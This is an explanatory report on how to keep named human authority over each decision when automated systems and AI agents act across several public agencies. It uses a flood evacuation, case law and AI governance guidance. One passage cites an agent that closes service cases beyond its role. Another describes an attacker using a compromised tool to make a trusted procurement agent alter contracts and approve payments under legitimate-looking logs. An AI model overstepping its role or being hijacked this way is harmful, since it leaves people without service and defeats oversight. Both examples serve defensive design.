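# Keeping human authority at each decision in automated systems that span several agencies

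## Authority over decisions shared between organisations

Some software now passes a case, an alert or a request through several organisations and carries out the resulting actions. Such a process has many decision points, which are steps where it can go more than one way and the choice affects someone. Humans keep authority over the process if a named authority makes the choice at each of these steps. A named authority is a person, office or institution that has the power to decide and is recorded as having decided. Even before such software existed, emergency managers had to coordinate the decisions of separate public agencies, each with its own legal powers, often within hours.

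### A flood evacuation

Suppose a forecast office predicts at two in the morning that a river will top its banks by dawn. Software at the county's emergency office matches the forecast to a map of homes and drafts an evacuation of one district. An incident commander, the official in charge of the response on the ground, then has to decide whether to order people out. If she does, police have to close the river road, a transport agency has to find buses for people without cars, and the emergency office has to alert the district.

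| Decision point | What is open | Who decides | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Whether people must leave, from which streets and by when | Incident commander | The order takes effect |
| Road closure | Which roads to close and when, given that residents need a way out | Police | Officers put up barriers |
| Buses | How many to pull from ordinary service, and whether drivers may enter the district | Transport agency | Buses leave the depot |
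| Alert | The wording, the area and the channels | Emergency office | Phones receive the message |

Routing means sending a proposal to whoever must handle it next. In an evacuation, routing doesn't determine whether people should leave, but a proposal sent to the wrong office may never reach anyone who can decide. The *Emergency evacuations policy revision* from Cass County, North Dakota, requires the emergency manager to contact the chief elected official of the jurisdiction in question and obtain authority for the evacuation. The decision commits an agency to a course of action, and execution, which can come much later, changes something outside the system.

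CBS News reviewed radio recordings from the July 2025 floods in Kerr County, Texas, in which a firefighter asked at 4:22 a.m. for a CodeRED, the county's phone alert, to tell residents of Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor had to approve it. A sergeant approved the request one minute later, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), but the alert did not go out for another 40 minutes. In a log that ended with the approval, the matter would have appeared settled at 4:23.

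### Authority, responsibility and accountability

*Lesson 3*, which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses to teach incident commanders, defines authority as the right or obligation to act for a jurisdiction or for one of its departments or agencies. In ordinary administrative usage, responsibility is the duty to see that a function gets done, and accountability is the obligation to answer for it afterwards to a superior, a court, legislators or the public. Someone who holds authority delegates it by letting another person, body or piece of software act within stated limits, as far as the law allows. FEMA mentions only individuals and agencies in its own definition of delegation, and holds that delegation transfers authority but leaves responsibility with whoever granted it.

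In the flood, if the county executive delegates the power to order evacuations and goes to bed, the incident commander has the authority but the executive is still responsible for the function. FEMA's *Delegation of Authority* allows the executive to delegate that power in writing or orally. The commander then keeps the powers until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over or someone removes her for cause.

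FEMA's *Evacuation Operations*, a model plan for a fictional county, gives the sheriff and city police the primary responsibility and authority to conduct an evacuation, but not to decide whether one is needed. An incident commander or the authority declaring the disaster must first direct them to evacuate the area.

The person who sends an alert may have no authority of her own. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* distinguishes the alerting authority, which is a jurisdiction, from the alert originator, who is the person sending the alert under that jurisdiction's policies. The two can belong to different governments. FEMA's *IPAWS Newsletter* (2023) describes a policy that lets the federal office running the national alert system send an alert on behalf of a local body, and under that body's authority, when the local body has exhausted every other means.

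A person can also be held accountable for a decision they took no part in. Larry Leitha, the Kerr County sheriff, had to explain to state legislators what happened on a night when a volunteer fire chief asked for the alert and a sergeant approved it.

### Which human, and with what power

"Human in the loop" usually means that nothing happens until a person acts. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Both terms describe a person's position relative to the machine but don't specify who that person is. The Kerr County dispatcher and the fire chief who made the request were both in the loop, but the dispatcher could not approve anything.

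Officials sometimes disagree about who has the power to decide. The Herald's *In light of Silvana flood confusion, who can order evacuations?* (2024) describes such a dispute in Snohomish County, Washington. During the 2022 Bolt Creek fire, the incident commander, local fire chief Eric Andrews, decided to evacuate more than 400 homes. A staff member from the county's emergency department questioned whether he could, but the department later clarified that incident commanders can trigger an evacuation. In King County, a spokesperson for the equivalent department said only the county executive could issue the recommendation. Andrews disagreed, citing legal advice his fire service had received. A record of his decision reading "approved by a human" would have been accurate whether or not his approval had legal force.

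One official can have authority over only part of an action, so identifying the office is not quite enough either. *Legal Guidelines for Flood Evacuation* (1997), from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes such a case. Under section 409.5 of the state's Penal Code, a police officer could close a threatened area at once by spoken order, but it was unclear whether the officer could also force out people already inside. The guidelines advised local governments to declare a local emergency and order the evacuation under that declaration instead. In the river road example, the same officer's approval might therefore be valid for closing the road with the barrier but doubtful as authority to force residents out of the houses beside it.

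### Trigger, decision, execution

Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, offer a simple model of how an organisation acts. A trigger starts a loop, a decision follows, and its execution changes the state of the world on which the organisation depends. An optional control stage after the decision, the execution or both sets boundaries and safeguards. In their example from car manufacturing, a part arrives (trigger), an inspection determines whether the paintwork is faulty (decision), and the part moves on or comes off the line (execution).

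A decision in one loop can set off further loops. In the flood, the forecast triggers the commander's decision, and her order triggers three more loops at the police, the transport agency and the emergency office. An approval gate is a control between decision and execution that stops the system from executing until a named authority has approved.

The model comes from a position paper that illustrates it with two manufacturing cases but does not test it. The model also describes a single company, whose management can generally assign any stage to anyone. Between agencies, the trigger for the next loop has to pass from one agency to another with different legal powers. The model has no stage for that transfer, so routing needs separate attention here.

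Either a person or software can handle any of the stages. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use Natarajan and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of system. In one, a person makes the decisions and the software supplies analysis or recommendations. In the other, the software runs the process and involves people selectively, for instance when an action has a large financial or operational impact, when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, or when a rule requires it. The person may then approve or reject, add context or a correction, or only monitor.

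Software that assists the incident commander would show her the predicted water depth on each street and leave her to draw the evacuation zone. If the software decides instead, it would draw the zone itself and refer it to her only if it contained more than, say, 200 homes. In a large flood, she may see much the same screen either way, but she would never see a 150-home zone drawn by the software that decides. The human decision behind that zone is the 200-home threshold, and the person who set it may work for a different agency or for a supplier.

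Cheng and Cheng associate assisting software with the risk that people misread its output or rely on it too much, and deciding software with the risk that the model itself acts wrongly. They reserve the label "human-in-the-loop" for deciding software, which is nearly the opposite of what many officials would take the phrase to mean. They also expect systems to move from assisting to deciding as software gains the ability to execute actions. They suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that some decisions can safely be left to the software, which assumes that the people approving them actually checked each one.

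### Unified Command

American emergency services have a developed practice for acting jointly without merging their powers. They use the Incident Command System, a standard structure for managing emergencies of any size. It is part of the National Incident Management System, which FEMA's *Course Introduction* traces to a Californian firefighting scheme of the 1970s. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) defines command as directing, ordering or controlling "by explicit statutory, regulatory, or delegated authority". One incident commander often holds command, but when more than one agency or jurisdiction has primary authority, they can form a Unified Command.

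The members of a Unified Command perform the incident commander's function together. They may choose a spokesperson, but none of them is the incident commander. They agree on common objectives and direct a single staff. FEMA's *Unified Command* also lists a single incident action plan and a single system for ordering resources. Each organisation keeps authority, responsibility and accountability for its own personnel and resources.

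In the flood, the fire service, the police and the emergency office might agree on one plan to send the alert at three, close the road at four and have the district empty by five. Signing the plan does not give the fire chief the police's power to close the road. The transport agency may supply buses without joining, since FEMA does not expect every agency with resources at an incident to be a member. Its criteria for membership are legal authority or functional responsibility, a specific charge to manage a major part of the response, and a significant impact on the member's own area.

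It is less obvious how an agency can keep authority over staff who are following someone else's plan. Under FEMA's guide, everyone at an incident reports to a single supervisor within the incident's structure, and a home department's operations centre may not interfere with that chain. In practice, the department probably keeps authority only over what it commits, on what terms and for how long.

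Emergency operations centres, the off-site rooms where agencies pool information and coordinate resources, do not normally have command authority. In some cases, such as a snow emergency with no incident commander, the centre may direct operations itself. Software that connects several agencies would naturally be placed in such a centre because the information is there, although most of the authority to give orders usually lies elsewhere.

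This doctrine assumes that each member knows what powers it has, but the Washington officials did not agree on that. Unified Command does not change members' existing powers, and it cannot create a power that no member holds. It also does not replace rules about whose order prevails. In California, according to Cal OES, the county's order controls by statute if a city and its county both declare local emergencies over the same event and issue conflicting orders.

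### What automation adds

Speed is the most visible change. Software that sent each alert as soon as it was approved would have closed the 40-minute gap in Kerr County, but it would also have removed the time in which somebody might notice that an alert covered the wrong streets. Where people still have to give approval, the software can have the next proposal ready before they have read the last one, and a fast-moving emergency such as the 2025 Los Angeles fires adds pressure to shorten every pause.

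One decision can have a very wide reach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* explains that the national alert system takes one authenticated message from an authorised originator and distributes it over radio, television and mobile phones at once. Software can also multiply the number of decisions. If it split the flooded district into 50 zones and each zone needed an evacuation order, a closure, buses and an alert, officials would face 200 approvals instead of four.

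The hardest change to detect is that officials stop seeing some decision points. Lucia Schmit, who directs Snohomish County's emergency department, told The Herald that people appreciate one warning but not five, and that she did not want to discourage them from signing up for alerts. Officials therefore risk something whether or not they add a county message to one from the National Weather Service. If software suppressed duplicate alerts automatically, that choice would be settled every time without any official seeing it. The same applies to the forecast level at which the software drafts an evacuation and the order in which proposals appear in a duty officer's queue.

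### Three ways to retain authority

An agency can require approval of every action. The software prepares the evacuation order, the closure, the bus request and the alert, and each waits for the official who holds that power. The official approves or rejects a specific action, with its streets and times filled in.

Officials can instead approve limits in advance and let the software act within them. Emergency management already uses this kind of pre-authorisation between people, approving a defined class of actions under defined conditions. Cass County lets an incident commander from the sheriff's department or a local fire department evacuate a small number of buildings in smaller incidents. Cal OES describes standby orders, which a local governing body adopts before any flood and which take effect once it declares an emergency and conditions endanger life. The order specifies who may act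 on the body's behalf and what that person may do. Permission to issue public alerts is similar. Under guidance on the California Senate's website, applicants state their geographic area and the types of event for which they may send alerts. FEMA's *Delegation of Authority* lists legal and financial restrictions and reporting requirements, among other things, to include in a written delegation to an incident commander. None of these precedents gives authority to software. In the flood example, the transport agency's director might agree in advance that software may request up to ten of the agency's buses whenever a river gauge passes a set level.

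In the remaining arrangement, known as human on the loop, the software decides and acts while a named authority watches and can stop it. Marx and colleagues give a mild version from the paint shop, where the software both judges and sorts an unfamiliar part and a person checks its work. Another version is a veto window, in which the proposed action goes ahead after a fixed delay of, say, five minutes unless the named authority objects. Across several agencies, each authority's power to stop has to cover only the actions its own agency can take, so the police supervisor could halt a closure and the transport manager could recall the buses, but not the reverse.

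One evacuation can use all of these at once: the commander approves the order, the transport agency sets a limit on buses, and a police supervisor watches as the software changes the electronic road signs.

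## What law and public policy require of a decision-maker

When a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, normally only that official or body may exercise it. The rule is much older than case-routing software, and courts have mostly applied it to ministers, councils and regulators. It matters for such software because an approval gate can accept sign-off from anyone with a login, including people whose approval has no legal effect.

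Holding the power is not always enough either. Under a separate principle in Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives*, a paper on English public law, whoever holds a power must address their mind to the issue. The paper also describes a 1994 case from the London borough of Tower Hamlets, where a group of councillors and officers made housing decisions although it was not a council committee. Mr Justice Sedley called this "a grave abuse of power" because the law on public access to council meetings did not cover such a group. An informal coordination group drawn from several agencies could have the same weakness, even if its decisions were sensible.

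### Officials acting for a minister

Ministers cannot read every file that reaches their departments. In 1942 an official requisitioned the factory of the food company Carltona on behalf of the Commissioners of Works, who held the power under wartime regulations. The company objected that the responsible minister had not personally considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The UK Supreme Court later explained that responsible officials normally exercise a minister's powers under the minister's authority. In law the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

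The court also declined to look far into the merits. In a passage quoted in *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, a note on the case, Lord Greene limited judges to checking that a power fell within the "four corners" of the legislation and that its holder used it in good faith.

Within one department, a system could therefore probably route a requisition to any suitably senior official without a written delegation for each, but it could not safely route the same case to an official outside the department. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prison governors could not act for the justice secretary as departmental officials can, because governors hold a statutory office of their own. Prison staff had therefore kept prisoners in segregation beyond 72 hours without the secretary's authority, which the rules required.

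A minister must exercise some powers personally. In July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranks below the Secretary of State, signed an interim custody order against Gerard Adams in Northern Ireland. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted in 1975 for both attempts. Government papers released under the 30-year rule later indicated that the Secretary of State had not considered the case personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that he had to. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the order was therefore invalid, and the detention and convictions were unlawful. An approval logged only as "Northern Ireland Office" would not have shown which of the two ministers had considered the case.

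According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the Supreme Court in *R v Adams* considered the framework of the legislation, its wording and how seriously the power could affect someone. The more serious the consequences, the more likely Parliament wanted the Secretary of State to decide. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* notes earlier doubts about whether importance is relevant. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, a critical think-tank paper, describes two sections of a 2023 Act that Parliament designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively.

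### Letting another body settle the question

H. Lavender & Son wanted to extract sand and gravel from high-quality farmland and appealed to the Minister of Housing and Local Government after the planning authority refused permission. The minister dismissed the appeal because his stated policy was to refuse such applications whenever the Minister of Agriculture opposed them, as he did here. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give his objection great weight, but his policy had in effect let the Minister of Agriculture make a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister.

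A single condition in an automated workflow can reproduce this mistake. If a planning system rejects every application that the agriculture department objects to, the refusals will carry the housing department's name even though none of its officials made the decision. Sending those applications to a planning official instead would probably fix this, provided the official is free to grant permission despite the objection.

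A later case shows that automatic reliance on another body is not always unlawful. In 2004 the Audit Commission, which then rated English councils, labelled the London borough of Ealing "weak". Taylor reports in Community Care that Ealing would have qualified as "good" if a different inspectorate had not given its social services zero stars. Under the commission's rules, no council with that rating could score above "weak".

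Ealing won in the High Court. According to Cirell and Bennett's *The CPA's Achilles heel*, the judge followed Lavender in reasoning that a body must normally apply its own mind to the questions that determine its decision, and may not ordinarily change that decision whenever another body reaches a particular conclusion. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found no unlawful delegation in the commission's policy, as Public Finance's *Ealing council's weak rating was lawful, Appeal Court rules* (2005) reports. By Taylor's account, Lord Justice Keene reasoned that the commission had lawfully decided to "adopt certain principles".

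The cases are hard to distinguish, since the housing minister had also adopted his policy himself. The kind of power each body held probably best explains the difference. The commission was designing a rating scheme and could choose what counted in it, whereas the minister had to decide one applicant's appeal on its merits. On that reading, an agency with power to set criteria may include another agency's finding in them, and software may then apply the criteria. An agency that must weigh each case can't make the other agency's finding conclusive, and it makes little difference whether a clerk or a program applies the rule.

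### Outside bodies in American law

American federal law has a more explicit rule about handing decisions to outsiders. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the established telephone companies' networks competitors could use, considering, among other things, whether competitors would be impaired without access. For switches serving homes and small businesses, the FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide and left it to state commissions to make exceptions market by market.

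The states had almost unlimited discretion in defining markets. They were to end compulsory access in any market where they found at least three competitors besides the established company, or at least two independent firms offering their switches wholesale. Where neither condition held, they had to judge whether competition was feasible anyway. The FCC would step in if a state did not finish its analysis within nine months. A party unhappy with a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when, or whether, it would get one.

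In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's delegation of decisions to state commissions. Federal officials may pass decision-making authority to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but they may not pass it to outside bodies, private or governmental, without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The court rejected the FCC's arguments that Congress's silence was enough and that state commissions already regulated the field. It reasoned that when a decision leaves the agency, the public may no longer know whom to hold accountable, and the outside body may pursue its own aims.

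Matthew Stephenson, a law clerk at the time, recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023) that the earlier case law seemed a "confusing mess", with some decisions forbidding such arrangements and others apparently endorsing them. The court reconciled them by finding that the arrangements which judges had upheld involved no transfer of a decision at all. They were of three kinds:

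| Permitted role for an outside body | Example in the judgment | Possible use in a shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Its approval is a reasonable condition of the agency's own permission | A federal permit to drive on the Fire Island seashore required a similar permit from a neighbouring town | The transport agency sends buses only after police confirm that the road is safe |
| It gathers facts | A contractor surveyed residential treatment centres, and the federal agency kept the power to certify them | A forecast office supplies water depths for each street |
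| It gives advice | A private board could recommend policies for the schools of Washington, D.C. | Another agency's software recommends an evacuation zone |

The condition must have a reasonable connection to the agency's own decision, and an agency that takes advice must make the final decision itself. It may not "rubber-stamp" the recommendation, and if it has already given the decision away, a vague claim to have final authority does not make the arrangement lawful. The FCC also described the states' work as fact-finding, but the court disagreed because defining a market and applying a general standard to it require judgement. Software suppliers might describe a risk score as fact-finding in the same way, even though someone had to choose what the score measures and where to set the threshold.

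The ruling concerns powers that Congress gives to federal agencies. County and city powers in a flood come mostly from state law, which may be more or less permissive about sharing them. Many statutes also expressly authorise agencies to act through others, and the court's presumption does not apply in those cases.

### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

The dispute in all these cases is about who decided, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether anyone had made a decision at all.

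Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. According to the letter, the sum included the estimated interest. Pintarich paid it on time. The office later demanded further interest, and its lawyers argued that no one had decided to waive it.

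Two of the three judges agreed with the office. They thought a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not concluded that the office should give up the interest, so there was no decision. The majority thought the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often. The High Court later refused permission to appeal.

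Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work, and that complex decisions made without any human mental process were becoming ordinary. In his view, whether an agency had made a decision should depend on the circumstances in which it acted. Here, an officer with authority had caused an official letter to be sent, and the recipient had no way of knowing that no mental process lay behind it. Kerr thought it would undermine good administration to let an agency disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought.

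Both positions cause problems when software links several agencies. Under the majority's test, a resident may not be able to rely on a clear notice from an automated system, because no official reached the conclusion it announces. Under Kerr's dissent, a software error can commit an agency to something nobody there intended. The agency is usually better placed than the person affected to detect a mistaken notice, which is a fairly strong reason to prefer the dissent, but the majority's view is the law the court laid down.

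Legislators can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia's social security legislation does this for programs that the responsible departmental secretary has arranged to use. An official is then legally responsible for the output even if no person has considered the case, which became important in the Australian welfare cancellations.

### Scores and human involvement in data protection law

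Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

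If "solely" meant that no human was involved at any point, an organisation could avoid the article by having an official click "approve". The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that the details were a trade secret and that the lenders made the decisions.

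The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under these provisions to explain the score, and the bank might have to explain it without the information SCHUFA held.

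Suppose a tax agency's software scores benefit claimants for undeclared income, and a welfare agency suspends payment to nearly everyone above a threshold. Under SCHUFA, the tax agency's score could count as the decision, even though an official at the welfare agency confirms each suspension. How often the welfare agency departs from the score would be important evidence. The judgment refers to contracts, so applying it to benefits is an inference, but Article 22 is not limited to contracts, and claimants would face the same gap in protection if the score did not count as a decision. Police work on criminal offences largely falls under a separate EU directive, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

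The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister may also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

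The Act restricts significant automated decisions less than the GDPR does, though it keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other data, an organisation with a lawful ground for processing may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them make representations, and allows them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The organisation therefore need not give a human authority over the decision until after it is made, and then only if the person objects.

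Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had described meaningful involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying it is not enough.

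The British test and SCHUFA will often give the same result, since an official who follows almost every score is probably not much involved in the decision. But the Act focuses on the person taking the decision, so the rules on automation would not normally apply if a caseworker at the welfare agency considered the case conscientiously. In SCHUFA, the European court was willing to look past the last organisation to the one that produced the score. The British wording does not settle whether another organisation's score can itself be the decision, and UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it.

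### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software that assesses eligibility for public benefits or prioritises the dispatch of emergency services, and several systems used in border control. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military coalition could run its targeting or logistics software outside it.

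Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or places it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

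Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because overseers must have authority, someone who can see an error but may not correct it would not satisfy the article. The Act doesn't specify whether this means authority over the software or the legal power to make the underlying decision. A duty engineer might be able to stop an emergency dispatch system without having the right to decide where ambulances go.

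Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

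The Act's recital 73, which is explanatory and not binding, adds that the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. A border officer and a police analyst could therefore confirm the same match from different buildings. The Act does not require them to use different evidence, so they might both comply while making the same error from the same blurred photograph and similarity score.

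The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Public bodies are most likely to use remote identification in these fields. Article 26 separately requires police to obtain authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they use such a system on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person. The authorisation must come from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Police do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of the system's output.

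None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses, but legislators postponed them shortly beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, dispatch and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Until then, an agency using such software in Europe still has to comply with the GDPR, where it applies, and with its own administrative law.

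### Official guidance on AI agents

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments on agents, software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. It recommends tightly limited internal workflows in which accountable public servants make final decisions and authorise consequential actions. Under the guide, a person should review any step that changes a system's state, such as sending, publishing, approving or spending, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action.

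Under the guide, each agent needs a clearly named role accountable for its outcomes, with a delegate to cover absences. When an owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken it over, and it should have a way to pause the agent whenever ownership is unclear. Departments should also estimate how much oversight a system will need and plan how to staff it; few other provisions discussed here address the staff time that approvals take.

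One of its case studies describes an agent that drafts replies and routes service requests. During a surge, the agent begins closing cases because the ticketing software automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies and routing steps. This setting in separate software turns routing into a decision, and some clients receive incomplete service. The recommended design lets the agent draft replies but not send them or change a case's status, and pauses the agent if it triggers a closure.

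Canadian departments must also check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. Unlike the guide, the directive is mandatory for the federal departments it covers. It grades systems into four levels by their impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

The Australian equivalent is an addendum to the government's technical standard for AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June. Under its first criterion, agencies must assign responsibilities to AI agents and accountability for their decisions to a human, even where the agents decide autonomously over many steps. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that this may include defining accountability for data exchanged with third-party or external systems. The addendum requires oversight by a human in the loop or on the loop, and suggests processes for human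 intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

Australia leaves more room for software to act alone than Canada does. An Australian agency could let a software agent change case records while an official watches, whereas the Canadian guide would have a person confirm each change unless it was low in impact and easy to undo. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives "human on the loop" as its example of suitable oversight, but in the same document it also recommends workflows with clearly defined decision points and approvals.

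Cybersecurity bodies are more cautious than either. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The official text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of the decisions in an evacuation.

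A human should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For high-stakes actions, the guidance recommends human approval in addition to agreement among several agents. It also recommends that agents not pass on authority without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and the whole chain of grants is recorded.

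The guidance illustrates the risk with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because these actions use a trusted identity, the logs appear legitimate, and a decision record can name someone who had the authority to make the decision but never made it.

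All this guidance tends to identify the person responsible for an agent, who may not be the person entitled to make the decision. In the flood, the emergency office's technology manager might own the agent that drafts the evacuation order, keep it within its permissions and answer for its faults, but the incident commander would still have to give the order. A department could follow every recommendation about agent ownership and still send the order to the technology manager for approval.

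### Binding force and joint action

Most of the binding provisions apply to one body at a time, even when they restrict what it may hand to another.

| Source | Force | Relevance to several bodies acting together |
|---|---|---|
| *Carltona* and *Adams* | UK case law, with Parliament's later response to *Adams* | Officials may act for their own minister, unless the power is personal |
| *Lavender* | English case law | A body may consult another but may not let it decide |
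| D.C. Circuit | US case law on federal powers | An agency needs authority from Congress to hand a decision to an outside body |
| *Pintarich* | Australian case law | None directly; an automated notice may express no decision |
| GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | Binding in the EU | One organisation's score can be the decision when another relies on it heavily |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Binding | No specific rule for a score from another body |
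| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | In law, but high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | The two people who verify a match may come from different organisations |
| Government of Canada | Guidance, alongside a mandatory directive | Mainly concerns a department's own agents |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Described as best practice, though some criteria use "must" | Suggests defining accountability with external systems |
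| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Advice | Covers trust and delegation between agents, not the legal powers of public bodies |

In the Australian addendum, "must" marks the criteria an agency has to meet to follow the standard, but it cannot give an official a statutory power or create a new right for a member of the public. The joint cybersecurity guidance likewise carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice.

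Under Article 26 of the GDPR, organisations that jointly determine why and how they process personal data must agree on their respective duties and make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Those people can exercise their data protection rights against any of the organisations, regardless of the agreement's terms. Police, a transport agency and an emergency office that share a list of residents who need help to evacuate might need such an agreement. A resident could learn from it whom to ask for a copy of her data, but the power to order her out of her house would still have to come from another law.

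## Assigning each decision to the right person or body

The law may give an incident commander the power to order an evacuation, but software also needs to know who that is tonight and how to reach her. Agencies can get there in five steps. They list the decision points, state the legal power behind each one, match each power to an office, find the person on duty in that office, and name a substitute. The result is a register with one row per decision. For the flood, it might look like this:

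| Decision point | Power | Office | On duty tonight | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order people out of the riverside district | Written delegation from the county executive | Incident commander | Fire chief on shift | Deputy named in the same delegation |
| Close the river road | Police power to close a threatened area | Police shift supervisor | Night sergeant | Supervisor of the next district |
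| Send buses | Transport agency's control of its own fleet | Duty manager | Night manager | Operations director |
| Alert the district | County's permission to issue public alerts | Emergency office | Duty officer | Second duty officer |

Each step depends on the one before. If the agencies identify the wrong power for a decision, even an accurate rota will send the case to someone who has no authority to decide it.

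### Building the register

Agencies can find most decision points by listing every action the software can take and tracing each one back to the choices that lead to it. They also have to look for choices that result in no action, such as suppressing a duplicate alert, because tracing back from actions won't find them. A list based on one program's design will still miss choices made by the programs connected to it. In the Canadian guide's example, the agent's designers would probably have left closing a case off their list, because separate ticketing software closed cases automatically.

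*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) draws on other research to describe three stages at which companies give AI agents authority in supply chains. Agents interpret and prioritise information while people validate the result. They plan and carry out work within limits that people set. They also allocate tasks and coordinate other decision-makers while people monitor and intervene if necessary. A register that covered only the planned work would leave out earlier choices, such as software ranking one flooded street as more urgent than another.

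Trumpler and colleagues also note that agents can create, change and reorder their own tasks while they run, whereas older automation followed a fixed workflow, so no register written before launch can be complete. The agencies need a rule for unlisted steps, and the safest is probably for the software to stop and ask a person to assign the step before it continues.

For each row, someone has to cite the statute, regulation or written delegation that allows the decision. This can split a row in two. In California, for example, "clear the river road" needs one row for closing the area and another for forcing people out of it. If the citation cell is empty, nobody in the process may lawfully take that decision, even if a senior manager's name is entered. The agencies can obtain a delegation, an emergency declaration or new legislation, or they can leave the action out of the system.

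Matching each power to an office doesn't work when two agencies claim the same power, as happened with evacuations in Washington State. The agencies might settle the dispute with legal advice, or with a rule of precedence like the one California applies when a city and its county issue conflicting orders. A written agreement can settle which agency will use a power that both hold, but it can't give the power to an agency that lacks it. If the agencies leave the question open, software designed to get a quick answer might send the request to both offices and act on the first approval. An official who refused might not learn until the evacuation began that the other agency had approved it.

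The opposite problem is that nobody claims the decision. The bus agency carries people who can climb aboard and the ambulance service carries patients, so neither may think it has to collect a care home resident in a wheelchair. The register needs a fallback office that finds someone to take responsibility for such cases.

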